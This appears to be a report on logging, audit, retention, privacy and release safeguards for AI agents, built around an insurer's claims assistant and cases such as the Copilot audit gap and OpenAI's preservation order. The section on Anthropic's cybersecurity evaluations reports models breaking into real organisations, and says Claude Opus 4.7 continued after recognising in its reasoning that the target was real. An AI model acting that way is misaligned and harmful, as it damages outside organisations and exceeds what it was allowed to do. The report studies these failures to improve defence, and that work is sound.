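A log can omit an important call even if every entry in it is accurate. The insurer can reduce this risk by sending every tool call through a single gateway that records it. The gateway holds the only credential for the payment system, so any payment call that bypasses it fails. It also writes its first log entry before forwarding a call, and blocks the call if it can't write that entry.

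Recording this way need not slow the assistant noticeably. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports median delays of 12.5 to 81.6 millionths of a second, depending on the kind of record.

The insurer then has to check the recording point against an independent source, a step called reconciliation. For example, if the payment system lists 312 payments under the assistant's identity on one day and the audit log contains 310, two payments are missing from the log.

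Comparing totals can miss errors that cancel out. If the log omits three payments and contains three successes that never happened, both totals are 312. Matching the payment references avoids this. If P is the set of payments in the payment system and L is the set in the audit log, the insurer should look at both differences:

P \ L = payments that the audit log omits

L \ P = payments in the audit log that the payment system never made

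If the log is complete and accurate, both sets are empty. A payment in P \ L may result from a fault in the gateway, or from someone who has copied the assistant's credential and is using it from elsewhere.

Refused calls need a different comparison because they never reach the payment system. The decision point can keep its own count of refusals, and the insurer can compare that with the gateway's entries. An unregistered agent may have no log at all, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regularly comparing the register of agents with the agents actually running.

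### The gap in Copilot's audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions about an organisation's documents, and its audit records are supposed to identify the documents it used. In 2025 it read some files without recording which ones. Zack Korman noticed the omission on 4 July while testing a product that relied on the log, and he reported it to Microsoft the same day. He describes the problem in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*.

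Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had already described the problem at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, according to heise online's *AI assistant*. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* dates the fix to 17 August 2025. Microsoft rated the problem "important", but Korman writes that the company told him on 14 August it had no plans to inform customers.

Copilot could still read only files the signed-in user had permission to read, so access control continued to work. The missing records would have shown which files people had read through Copilot. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) classifies the case as an AI incident partly because the flaw undermined organisations' ability to detect unauthorised access. None of these accounts identifies anyone who exploited the flaw or gives the number of missing records.

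Korman found the gap by accident, and he argues that any organisation that used Copilot before 18 August therefore probably has an incomplete log. His employer sells security products, and one accidental discovery doesn't show how common the omissions were, but customers have no way to show they were rare. A file's absence from the Copilot records for that period is therefore poor evidence that nobody read it.

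Copilot created an audit entry for the conversation but left the file out of it, so the number of entries could match the number of conversations even though a file read was missing. Finding the gap required checking individual file reads against the log.

Customers apparently had no independent record of the files Copilot read. When a person opens a document in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, the audit log records a file access. Korman explains that a read through Copilot appears only as a Copilot interaction. He considers this correct, and it does separate the person's act from the assistant's. But when the Copilot entry omits the file, no ordinary file-access entry shows that it was read. If SharePoint also logged every file it delivered to Copilot, under a separate label, customers could compare those entries with Copilot's.

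After the fix, Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reported a retest in which the audit record contained the file's details. Customers can also check audit records against compliance records in users' mailboxes and the conversation history available through an interface. Microsoft supplies all of these sources, though, and a fault in shared code could affect more than one.

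### Testing with known actions

A customer can test a vendor's log without seeing how the software works, by performing a list of known actions and checking that each one produces the right entry.

Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a test of the logging in Microsoft's tool for building agents. In August 2025, researchers created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it. They waited 24 hours for late entries, then compared the log with the events that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged. The log lacked four kinds of administrative event, covering changes to authentication, logging, sharing and publication. Microsoft corrected this by October.

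In November two of the four were missing again. Datadog found that the entries appeared only sometimes or not at all. In March 2026 Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem. Datadog sells monitoring that uses these logs, so it had reason to look, but its procedure is simple enough for a customer to repeat.

Detecting an intermittent logging fault takes many test actions. If a log omits 5% of events at random, a test of 20 actions has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of missing the fault. With 100 actions, the chance falls to 0.6%. The insurer should also repeat the test after each software update, because the vendor may reintroduce an old fault.

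The documentation can also be wrong. Datadog originally reported a fifth missing event, but Microsoft replied that the software was logging it as intended and changed the documentation.

### Making alterations visible with a hash chain

Reconciliation can show that the gateway recorded a payment. The insurer also needs to know whether anyone changed the record afterwards. A hash function computes fingerprints like those the insurer uses for approved prompts. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each record also depends on the fingerprint of the record before it:

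h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

H is the hash function, h(i) is the hash stored with record i, and h(0) is a fixed starting value.

In a toy version, each record is a payment in dollars, h(0) is 0, and H multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the payment and keeps the last three digits. The first hash is 420. The second payment is $95, so the second hash is 7 × 420 + 95 = 3,035, which becomes 035. Suppose someone later changes the second payment to $495.

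| Record | Original payment | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $420 | 420 | 420 |
| 2 | $95 | 035 | 435 |
| 3 | $310 | 555 | 355 |
| 4 | $180 | 065 | 665 |

If the intruder changes only the payment, an auditor who recomputes the second hash gets 435 but finds 035 in the log. If the intruder also replaces 035 with 435, the third record's hash no longer matches, because it should now be 355. To hide the change, the intruder has to rewrite every later hash.

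Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two different records with the same hash. The toy function lacks this protection.

The chain does not show whether records have been removed from its end. If the intruder deletes record 4, the first three records still fit together and the log looks like one that stopped earlier. An intruder who controls the whole store can also change record 2 and recompute everything after it, which produces a valid chain ending in 665.

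An auditor who keeps the latest hash elsewhere can detect whether the log has been shortened or rewritten. If her copy shows that record 4 has the hash 065, a shortened log will have no record 4, and a rewritten log will have a different hash there. If she receives the latest hash once an hour, an intruder could still remove records added since the last one without contradicting her copy, so a longer interval would let more records disappear unnoticed.

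*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites the Agent Flight Recorder, a system that chains records in this way and can publish summary hashes on a public ledger. In tests on artificial data, it detected edited, deleted and reordered records. A hash chain cannot reveal an event that the software never recorded, so it would not have helped with the Copilot gap. It also cannot show whether an entry was true when it was recorded.

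### Who keeps the log

Someone other than the person who stores the log should also hold its latest hash. In the insurer's permission table, the log custodian stores the records and the auditor reads them. If the system also sends each hour's final hash to the auditor, the custodian can't rewrite older records without her noticing, though the two could still conspire to do so.

The custodian of the hashes must not also administer the assistant. The custodian could work in a different department or at an outside company, but an outside custodian is safer for records about executives.

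Agents don't need write access to the log, because the gateway can record their actions without their help. The log store should run on a separate machine and accept new entries only from the gateway and other approved recorders, which should not be able to change existing entries.

Sometimes the insurer has a good reason to delete a record, such as a limit on how long it may keep medical details. The agencies require a person to review deletion requests, and this works best if the reviewer is neither the requester nor someone whose actions appear in the records. The reviewer should check whether an investigation needs the material. The deletion should then have its own log entry, listing the requester, the reviewer and the reason.

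Deleting a whole record, even for a good reason, would break the hash chain. The sample record avoids this problem by including only a fingerprint of the conversation, while the text is stored separately. The insurer can delete the text and keep the fingerprint, so the chain stays intact and the log still shows that a conversation took place.

However, a fingerprint can reveal a short text. If a field contains one of a thousand possible diagnoses, someone can compute the fingerprint of each and find the match. A keyed hash prevents this by including a secret in the calculation. The insurer then has to keep that secret from people who are allowed to read the log but not the medical details.

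## What it costs to keep every record

The hashes that protect a log take up almost no space. Prompts, documents and tool results take up far more, and the amount depends mainly on how often the log repeats them.

Suppose the insurer expands from one claims assistant to 1,000 agents, each making 500 tool calls a day. If an average record takes 20 kilobytes, the daily volume is:

1,000 × 500 × 20 KB = 10,000,000 KB = 10 GB

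A language model usually receives its whole context again at every step, including the system prompt, the conversation so far and the documents the agent has retrieved. If repeating that context in each record brings it to 400 kilobytes, the agents produce 200 gigabytes of records a day, or 73 terabytes a year instead of 3.65.

Storage alone may still be affordable. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing a year of the larger log would cost about $1,460 a month. Searching the log, paying people to examine it and protecting it from thieves will probably cost more than storing it.

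### Storing less

Each context is mostly identical to the one before it, so the log can store the full context once per task and then only the changes. If 1,000 agents each do ten tasks a day, with 50 calls per task and a starting context of 400 kilobytes, the starting contexts take up 4 gigabytes a day. The changes add 10 gigabytes, for a total of 14 gigabytes instead of the 200 needed to store the full context with every call.

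To find out what the model received at call 40, an investigator then has to take the first context and apply 39 sets of changes in order. If one set is missing, she can't reliably reconstruct anything later in that task. Saving a full copy every ten calls limits the loss and raises the total to about 30 gigabytes. The log also has to record what each summary removed, or the investigator will think the model still had that text.

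Moving older records from fast storage to a cheaper, slower archive also saves money. This preserves the evidence, but investigators have to wait longer for it. If retrieval takes 12 hours, an intruder who is still active has that much more time to act. Monitoring software that searches only the fast storage also can't compare this week's payments with last year's, unless someone kept last year's totals.

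Sampling loses evidence. Suppose a handler sends five payments to an accomplice, and the insurer keeps a random 10% of its records. The chance that the log contains at least one of the five is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The chance that it contains all five is 1 in 100,000. Sampling also rules out reconciliation, because a payment that is missing from the log may have fallen outside the sample.

The insurer could instead keep a short record of every call. It would also keep the full text of calls that involve payments, refusals or changes to permissions. For routine calls, such as policy lookups, it would keep the full text of only a sample.

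### How long to keep records

A short retention period fails when someone discovers a problem late. If an intrusion began *D* days before its discovery and the log goes back only *R* days, the records from the first *D* − *R* days are missing. For example, if the intrusion began 90 days before its discovery and the log goes back 30, the investigator has no records from the first 60 days, including the intruder's arrival.

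Keeping logs for longer increases the amount of data a thief could steal or a court could demand. At 10 gigabytes a day, a 30-day log contains 300 gigabytes and a seven-year log contains about 25.6 terabytes, or 85 times as much.

The insurer can keep its audit records longer than the conversations, which it stores separately. If a record without the text takes 2 kilobytes, seven years of records take up about 2.6 terabytes, the same as eight months of full records. An investigator could still find out who approved an old payment and under which permission, but not what the handler asked the assistant.

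### The 2023 theft of US government email

In May and June 2023, a group that investigators link to China read email from 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US Commerce Secretary. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, describes how the victims found out.

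The State Department discovered the theft through a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records access to mailboxes. Microsoft, which ran the email service, made this log available only to customers who paid for a premium version. The department's analysts had used the log to write a rule that raised an alert when programs read mailboxes in an unusual way. The rule had produced false alarms before, and the June alerts could have been false too, but the department investigated and on 16 June contacted Microsoft, which had not detected the theft.

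The Commerce Department had not bought the premium version, so Microsoft collected the detailed log only after the discovery and could not supply earlier records. Microsoft first told the department that the thieves had taken data on 21 June, but audit logs it provided later showed access from 6 June. British victims also lacked the log, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre could not verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

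Microsoft dated the first access to 15 May, but the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that the theft might have begun earlier, because that date relied on logs kept for the standard 30 days. Microsoft also could not establish how the thieves had obtained the signing key they used. It believed a 2021 intrusion into its network was connected, but produced no specific evidence. If it was right, a 30-day log of that intrusion would have expired long before anyone had a reason to check it.

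The case supports paying for analysts as well as logs. The Board heard that few organisations examined this large log in detail, and that smaller ones would struggle to do so. A victim that bought the log but ignored it would have detected the theft no sooner than the Commerce Department did, although it could have used the log afterwards to work out which mailboxes the thieves had opened.

The Board recommended that cloud providers include a minimum standard of audit logging at no extra charge. Customers would presumably still pay for it through the overall price, but choosing a cheaper version would not leave them without the log.

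### The EU's six-month minimum

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III and certain AI in products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I. Whether the claims assistant counts as high-risk depends on what the insurer uses it for.

*Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records have to help people identify risks from the system and substantial changes to it, follow its performance after it goes on the market, and monitor its operation.

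Articles 19 and 26 require both the provider, which supplies the system under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it, to keep those logs when the logs are under their control. The current wording appears in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that EU financial services law already requires, and this probably applies to the insurer.

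The phrase "under their control" matters to an insurer that rents its assistant because the vendor may hold most of the logs. In that case, the vendor has the duty to keep them, and regulators can ask it for access. If the vendor keeps nothing, only the insurer's own logs remain.

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment adopted on 8 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The amendment's text on EUR-Lex attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that had not yet set up the responsible authorities. Models already on the market when the duties start to apply generally don't have to meet them unless their design changes significantly.

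Six months of logs would easily have covered the weeks of the 2023 email theft, but not the 2021 intrusion that Microsoft suspected.

### The privacy objection

An ordinary access log records that a claims handler opened a medical report at 2:03 p.m. A complete AI log also contains the passages the assistant retrieved from the report, the handler's questions about it, and everything else she typed. She may have asked how to tell her manager that she is pregnant, whether she can refuse overtime, or what a lump in her neck might be. The log also contains claimants' illnesses, debts and legal disputes, though the claimants never used the assistant or agreed to appear in it.

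A log of full conversations undermines the insurer's own permissions. The permission table gives the auditor no access to claim files, but if she can read the log, she can read whatever the assistant retrieved from those files. She might see more medical information than any handler can.

A complete log puts employees under surveillance, whatever the employer's reason for keeping it. An insurer that keeps one to catch fraud can later search it for slow workers, union organisers or the person who spoke to a journalist. Prompts also reveal what people don't understand and what they drafted but decided not to send. Nearly everyone in the log has done nothing wrong, and few employees can refuse to be logged without risking their jobs.

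The surveillance may even weaken security. Staff who expect their manager to read their prompts may stop asking questions that would have prevented a mistake. They may also paste a claim into a chatbot on their own phone, which the insurer does not log.

The AI Act gives employees only limited protection. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but the Act does not require the workers' consent. Member states may adopt stronger protections.

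### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A court can forbid an organisation to delete conversations that it has promised to delete. In 2025 the New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. On 13 May, US Magistrate Judge Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws might require it to delete.

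OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she refused within days. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete conversations because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That may be true of some users, but the order also applied to people who had deleted conversations about other matters, such as an illness.

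OpenAI had to preserve new conversations for about four and a half months. According to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, the court approved an agreement on 9 October that ended this duty as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside.

The publishers also sought access to ChatGPT conversations, initially 120 million of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025). OpenAI offered 20 million and estimated that anonymising them would take about 12 weeks. It also argued that 99.99% of the requested transcripts were irrelevant to the case, which would leave about 2,000 relevant ones in 20 million.

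OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers. Wang rejected this proposal, and Stein affirmed her decision and dismissed the privacy objection (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). Stein ruled on 5 January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026).

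Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected books and articles. At the rate OpenAI estimated for the first 20 million, anonymising 88 million logs would take about a year.

The 20 million conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). They all predate the preservation order, and the court could demand them because OpenAI still had them. A court can stop future deletions but can't recover what a company has already erased, so a short retention period protects only the conversations that have expired by the time the order arrives.

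### Ways to reduce the exposure

An organisation can protect the people in its log without giving up the log, but each method affects what the organisation can detect. Suppose a claims handler at an insurer approves twelve small payments to her brother's bank account over six weeks. In three conversations, she asks the assistant how the insurer chooses claims for audit.

| Method | How it works | What the insurer could still detect |
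|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Software masks names, account numbers and similar details | Twelve small payments, but not that they went to one account |
| Separate keys | The log store holds encrypted text, and someone else holds the key | The whole pattern, if the monitoring software can use the key |
| Access only on cause | People can open a conversation only for a recorded reason | The whole pattern, if software flags it first |
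| Aggregate analysis | Analysts see counts and totals, without any text | Perhaps a slightly high payment total, but none of the questions |
| Zero retention by the provider | The company that supplies the model deletes each prompt and answer at once | The whole pattern, but only from the insurer's own log |

The insurer can redact text before sending it elsewhere. Windows Report's *OpenAI Launches Privacy Filter, a New Model That Auto-Redacts Sensitive Data* describes a model that masks names, addresses, account details and secrets such as access keys, and can run on a customer's own computers. Masking access keys is an easy choice, because thieves want them and investigators rarely need them. But a person may be recognisable without a name, as in "the only vet in the village, who had a stroke in March". If the insurer gave each account number its own code and used it every time, the records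 would still reveal the brother's twelve payments, but whoever holds the list of codes could reverse the masking.

Separate keys protect the text from a thief who copies the log store and from the custodian who runs it. They also make deletion easier. If the insurer uses a new key each month, destroying an old key makes that month's conversations unreadable, even in forgotten backups. The keys give little protection against a court, which can order whoever holds them to decrypt the text.

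According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system flags it, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. The same rule at the insurer would stop managers from browsing their staff's prompts, but nobody would read a conversation the automated system missed. The insurer would also decide what counts as a reason to open a conversation, and could later widen the definition.

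Aggregate analysis works best for detecting misuse that involves large numbers, such as a handler opening 300 claim files in an afternoon. Totals for small groups need care because they can identify people. If a team of three had two conversations about depression last month, colleagues may guess whose they were.

### Contracts under which the provider keeps nothing

An insurer that rents its model also has to consider the provider's copy of each conversation. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. Approved business customers can get "zero data retention", which means OpenAI does not keep their prompts or answers after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists one exception, which is that the company still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual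 review and reporting.

Zero retention leaves almost no conversation text at the provider for a thief to steal or a court to demand. The provider can still check each request as it arrives, but it can't compare the request with earlier ones. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Each question could be harmless on its own, and the danger is visible only when the questions are read together.

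For this reason, Anthropic ended zero retention for its most capable models on 9 June 2026 and began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that the requirement overrode existing zero-retention agreements. Customers with such agreements had to accept the change or do without those models, so a zero-retention contract may not protect future work.

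Both companies have since announced ways to look for patterns without letting their employees read the text. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems examine related conversations. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure. Another option, still under development, would store it on OpenAI's infrastructure, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. If the systems detect a risk, OpenAI learns only its type and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account.

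Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, which stores the records in the customer's own cloud account and sends warnings directly to the customer. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing, reading, writing and transferring the data. Anthropic plans to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026, and lets eligible customers use the models with zero retention in the meantime.

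Neither announcement includes detection rates, so customers can't yet tell how much misuse these systems would catch. A criminal who spreads requests across several companies' accounts may also be harder to detect if each company's records are stored separately. These systems change who holds the conversations, but the customer still has a log that a thief could steal or a court could demand.

The customer should receive the warnings, because it knows its own staff and can investigate a stolen password or a dishonest handler more easily than the provider can. The insurer should also send the warnings to its auditor, in case the administrator who receives them is the person misusing the model.

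## Safeguards set before an AI system is released

A provider's warning about misuse of the model reaches the insurer only after the misuse has started, but the insurer can prevent some of it by setting limits before anyone gets access. A pre-deployment mitigation is a safeguard that an organisation chooses, configures and tests before users or agents can use the system. A run-time control, such as the gateway that blocks an excessive payment, acts while the system is in use.

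The same permission can belong to both stages. The insurer designs and tests the $500 payment limit before launch, and the gateway enforces it on every payment afterwards. The live system has to use the version of the permission table that the insurer tested. If someone edits the table between the last test and the launch, the test results no longer describe the live system.

### Limits on the model and limits on its reach

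A developer can limit a model's behavior by training it to refuse some requests and filtering its inputs and outputs, and can limit its access through permissions and isolation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, sorts safeguards for agents into similar layers: the model, the guardrails around it, the harness (the software that turns its output into actions) and the tools.

Training makes a bad response less likely but doesn't rule it out. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, which try to get forbidden help from a model, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If every request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, someone who made ten requests would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). The real risk should be lower, because OpenAI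 also uses classifiers and looks for abuse across conversations.

A limit on what an AI system can access or do still holds when the model's training or filters fail, because a separate program enforces it, as the gateway does for payments. But if someone configures the limit wrongly, it may fail every time. Testing a permission therefore takes fewer attempts than testing whether the model refuses requests as it should, which requires many varied prompts. Testers mostly need to try one action just inside the limit and one just outside it, and repeat both checks after every change.

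### Deciding what the assistant can reach

Preparation starts with a list of everything the system can reach. The National Law Review reports that NIST urges organisations to keep inventories of their models, agents, keys, datasets and permissions, and to map how data flows through the whole system. In slides for NIST's May 2026 workshop, Saul (2026), manager of Amazon Web Services' customer incident response team, adds a description of how the system fails, including where a compromise could look like normal behaviour.

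The insurer should base its list on what the assistant's credentials permit. If its mail account can send to any address, the list has to include that, even if the designers intended the assistant to email only claimants. The list should also cover indirect access. If the assistant can save files in a folder from which another program automatically pays invoices, it can in effect make payments without a payment tool.

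The next step is threat modelling, or working out how someone or something could cause harm through each item on the list. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest using published risk catalogues, such as MITRE ATLAS and those from the OWASP GenAI Security Project. The insurer can then pair each threat with a safeguard and a test.

| Threat | Safeguard | Test and expected result |
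|---|---|---|
| A false invoice redirects a payment | Payments go only to the account the claimant confirmed | An invoice lists another account, and the payment fails |
| A handler exceeds her limit | The handler role can approve up to $500 | $500 succeeds and $500.01 fails |
| A stranger receives medical details | Letters go only to addresses on the claim | A letter to an unlisted address fails |
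| A thief copies the assistant's credential | The credential works only from the gateway | The credential fails from another computer |

The insurer can eliminate some threats by removing tools. Suppose the vendor's assistant comes with 12 tools, including a web browser, but processing claims requires only five. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may combine tools in unexpected sequences. Twelve tools can form 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs, while five can form only 20, few enough to test individually. The insurer should also cancel the credentials of the tools it removes, because another program might still use them.

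### The test environment that was connected to the internet

The insurer needs an isolated test environment with invented claims, a simulated payment system and no live credentials, so that it can run these tests without paying real money or writing to real claimants. The October 2026 practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA also recommend using infrastructure that operators discard after a single use, and restricting agents to a strict list of network destinations that they can reach only through a monitored gateway.

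Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests that lacked this isolation. Three Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information.

The machines in the environment had a live internet connection, but Anthropic's testers believed they had none, and their prompt told the models so. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the environment, and says that neither company knew about the connection.

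Before the exercise, a simple attempt to reach an outside address from each machine would have shown that the machines had internet access they weren't supposed to have. Anthropic says that carefully validating all internet access paths and monitoring the test logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The validation has to cover every path, because a machine that can't open a website may still be able to download software from a public server.

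In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and got access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code that ran on 15 outside systems, and used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application.

The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic found them only in July, after a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. It began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day and identified all three incidents the next day. The two organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed anything. The evidence had therefore been in Anthropic's records for up to three months.

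Anthropic had left out the filters and monitoring it uses on released models to measure what the models could do. The models still had their safety training, but its effect was uneven. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 eventually identified the target as real in its written reasoning and continued anyway. Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning that the attack might be real but concluded that the environment was a simulation. The research model stopped after concluding that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

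Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (their tendency to act as their developers intend). That fairly describes the missing isolation but fits the Opus 4.7 runs less well. Anthropic was also discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Whatever METR concludes about the models, blocking the internet connection would have kept all three away from the organisations they attacked.

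### Testing refusals, logs and shutdown

Once the environment is isolated, the insurer can test the assistant's permissions. Its first permission table for the assistant has six roles and 15 operations, or 90 combinations. The table allows 23 of these, if a supervisor's $10,000 limit also covers payments up to $500. The system should refuse the other 67. A team that tests only whether people can do their jobs will skip those 67, so a system that allowed everything would pass.

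The insurer should send each forbidden request both through the assistant and directly to the gateway. If a tester asks the assistant for a $2,400 payment and the model declines, the gateway never receives the request, so the test doesn't show whether the gateway would have blocked it.

Another test is to switch off the decision point and request a payment. The gateway should refuse, because nothing has confirmed that the payment is allowed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend fail-safe defaults like this, where an agent stops and refers uncertain cases to a person. They also want systems to keep working in part when one function fails, so during the test the assistant should still be able to draft letters that don't need the decision point.

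The insurer can use the same tests to check the log, following the method Datadog applied to Copilot Studio. If it tries each of the 90 combinations once, it should find 90 attempts in the log, of which 67 are refusals, each with the right role and reason. The insurer should also try to change a log entry using the assistant's identity, and check that the attempt fails.

To test an alarm, the insurer performs a harmless action that should set it off, such as opening 300 invented claim files. Someone then confirms that the person on duty received the alert and knew what to do, because a test of the software alone would not detect that alerts were being emailed to a former employee.

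The shutdown test should measure how long the assistant can keep acting after a shutdown. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in the May workshop doubted that isolating one computer would always stop an agent, since it may have access to many connected services. If the insurer closes the chat application but leaves a ten-minute payment token valid, a background process making one call every two seconds could still make 300 calls. A complete shutdown also revokes the token, and the test should confirm that the next call fails.

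Stopping an entire AI assistant may itself cause harm, for example if an insurer's claimants are waiting for emergency accommodation. Saul recommends preparing a decision tree before any incident, showing which parts the organisation can isolate without breaking its live service and the consequences of doing nothing. The insurer might plan to suspend payments immediately if the assistant makes a wrong one, but to stop the whole assistant only if it discloses medical records.

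### The person who decides on release

The Vanguard USA reports that, under the October practices, organisations should start training, tests or deployments only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. The practices also recommend that independent external auditors assess the controls, monitoring and incident detection. According to the National Law Review, one risk assessment can cover several runs, so leaders need not meet before each test.

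The insurer should name one person to approve the release, because a committee can approve it without any member feeling responsible. That person should not be a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date, and needs the authority to refuse, because otherwise whoever set the schedule has in effect made the decision. The release record should include the version tested, the failed tests, the remaining risks and the reasons for accepting them.

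### Widening access in stages

A release can begin with few users and few permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend phased deployment, in which an organisation increases an agent's access and autonomy gradually and reduces them again after failures. The insurer might use these stages:

| Stage | Users | What the assistant can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 handlers | Read claims and draft letters |
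| 2 | 40 handlers | Read claims and draft letters |
| 3 | 40 handlers | Also make payments up to $100 |
| 4 | 200 handlers | Also make payments up to $100 |
| 5 | 200 handlers | Also make payments up to $500 |

Each stage changes either the users or the permissions, so if errors increase at stage 3, the new payment permission is the likely cause. If the insurer had added 160 users at the same time, it would have to work out whether the payments or the inexperienced users were responsible.

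The number of payments without an error gives a rough measure of how much the insurer has learned. If the true error rate is *p* and errors are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* payments is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 correct payments, the insurer can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. At 50,000 payments a year, a 1% error rate could still mean 500 wrong payments, so the insurer might wait for 3,000 correct payments, which would lower the bound to 0.1%, or 50 wrong payments a year.

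The calculation applies only to payments like those already made. A $480 repair may involve more documents and more disputed facts than a $60 taxi fare, so success at stage 4 is weaker evidence about stage 5. Someone also has to check the payments, because an error nobody notices counts as a success. The insurer should decide before each stage how many errors would return the system to an earlier stage, since managers who have already announced the next stage may excuse the errors.

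### Restricted access to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used staged access for the cybersecurity abilities of GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold in its safety framework, meaning that with the right tools the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that Astra was the first model OpenAI had designated "Critical".

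OpenAI planned to offer the advanced cyber features first to a small group of testers, and later to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The version for general release can review code for security flaws and repair them. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), this version refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw can be used to attack a system.

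OpenAI distinguishes the default configuration from Daybreak Blue access to the same model. The general release seems to rely on refusals and filters to withhold abilities that the model still has. If these refusals and filters fail, an ordinary user might get some of the restricted help. OpenAI also expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work and planned to adjust them over time.

The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* describes Trusted Access for Cyber, a system for vetting users that OpenAI launched in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity online, companies can request access for a team, and security researchers who need the fewest restrictions can apply for an invitation-only tier. In April OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

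Vetting can establish that an applicant is a real person, and perhaps that they work for a security company and have done defensive work before, but not what they intend to do with the model. A defender may need a proof-of-concept exploit to convince a software company that a flaw is serious, and an attacker could use the same code to break in. An honest applicant may lose their password or let a colleague use the account. In the Claude Mythos case, people without Anthropic's approval reportedly got access through a contractor's environment.

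Admitting only a small group reduces the risk even if the vetting is imperfect. In an invented example, 10 of 10,000 applicants intend harm, and the vetting rejects nine of them and nobody else. If OpenAI admits everyone who passes, it admits one attacker. If it chooses 50 of the 9,991 who pass at random, the chance that the group includes the attacker is about 0.5%. Expanding the group raises that chance, so each expansion needs new evidence about the other safeguards. Verifying users' identities also makes it easier to investigate misuse and close the right account.

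### What tests before release can miss

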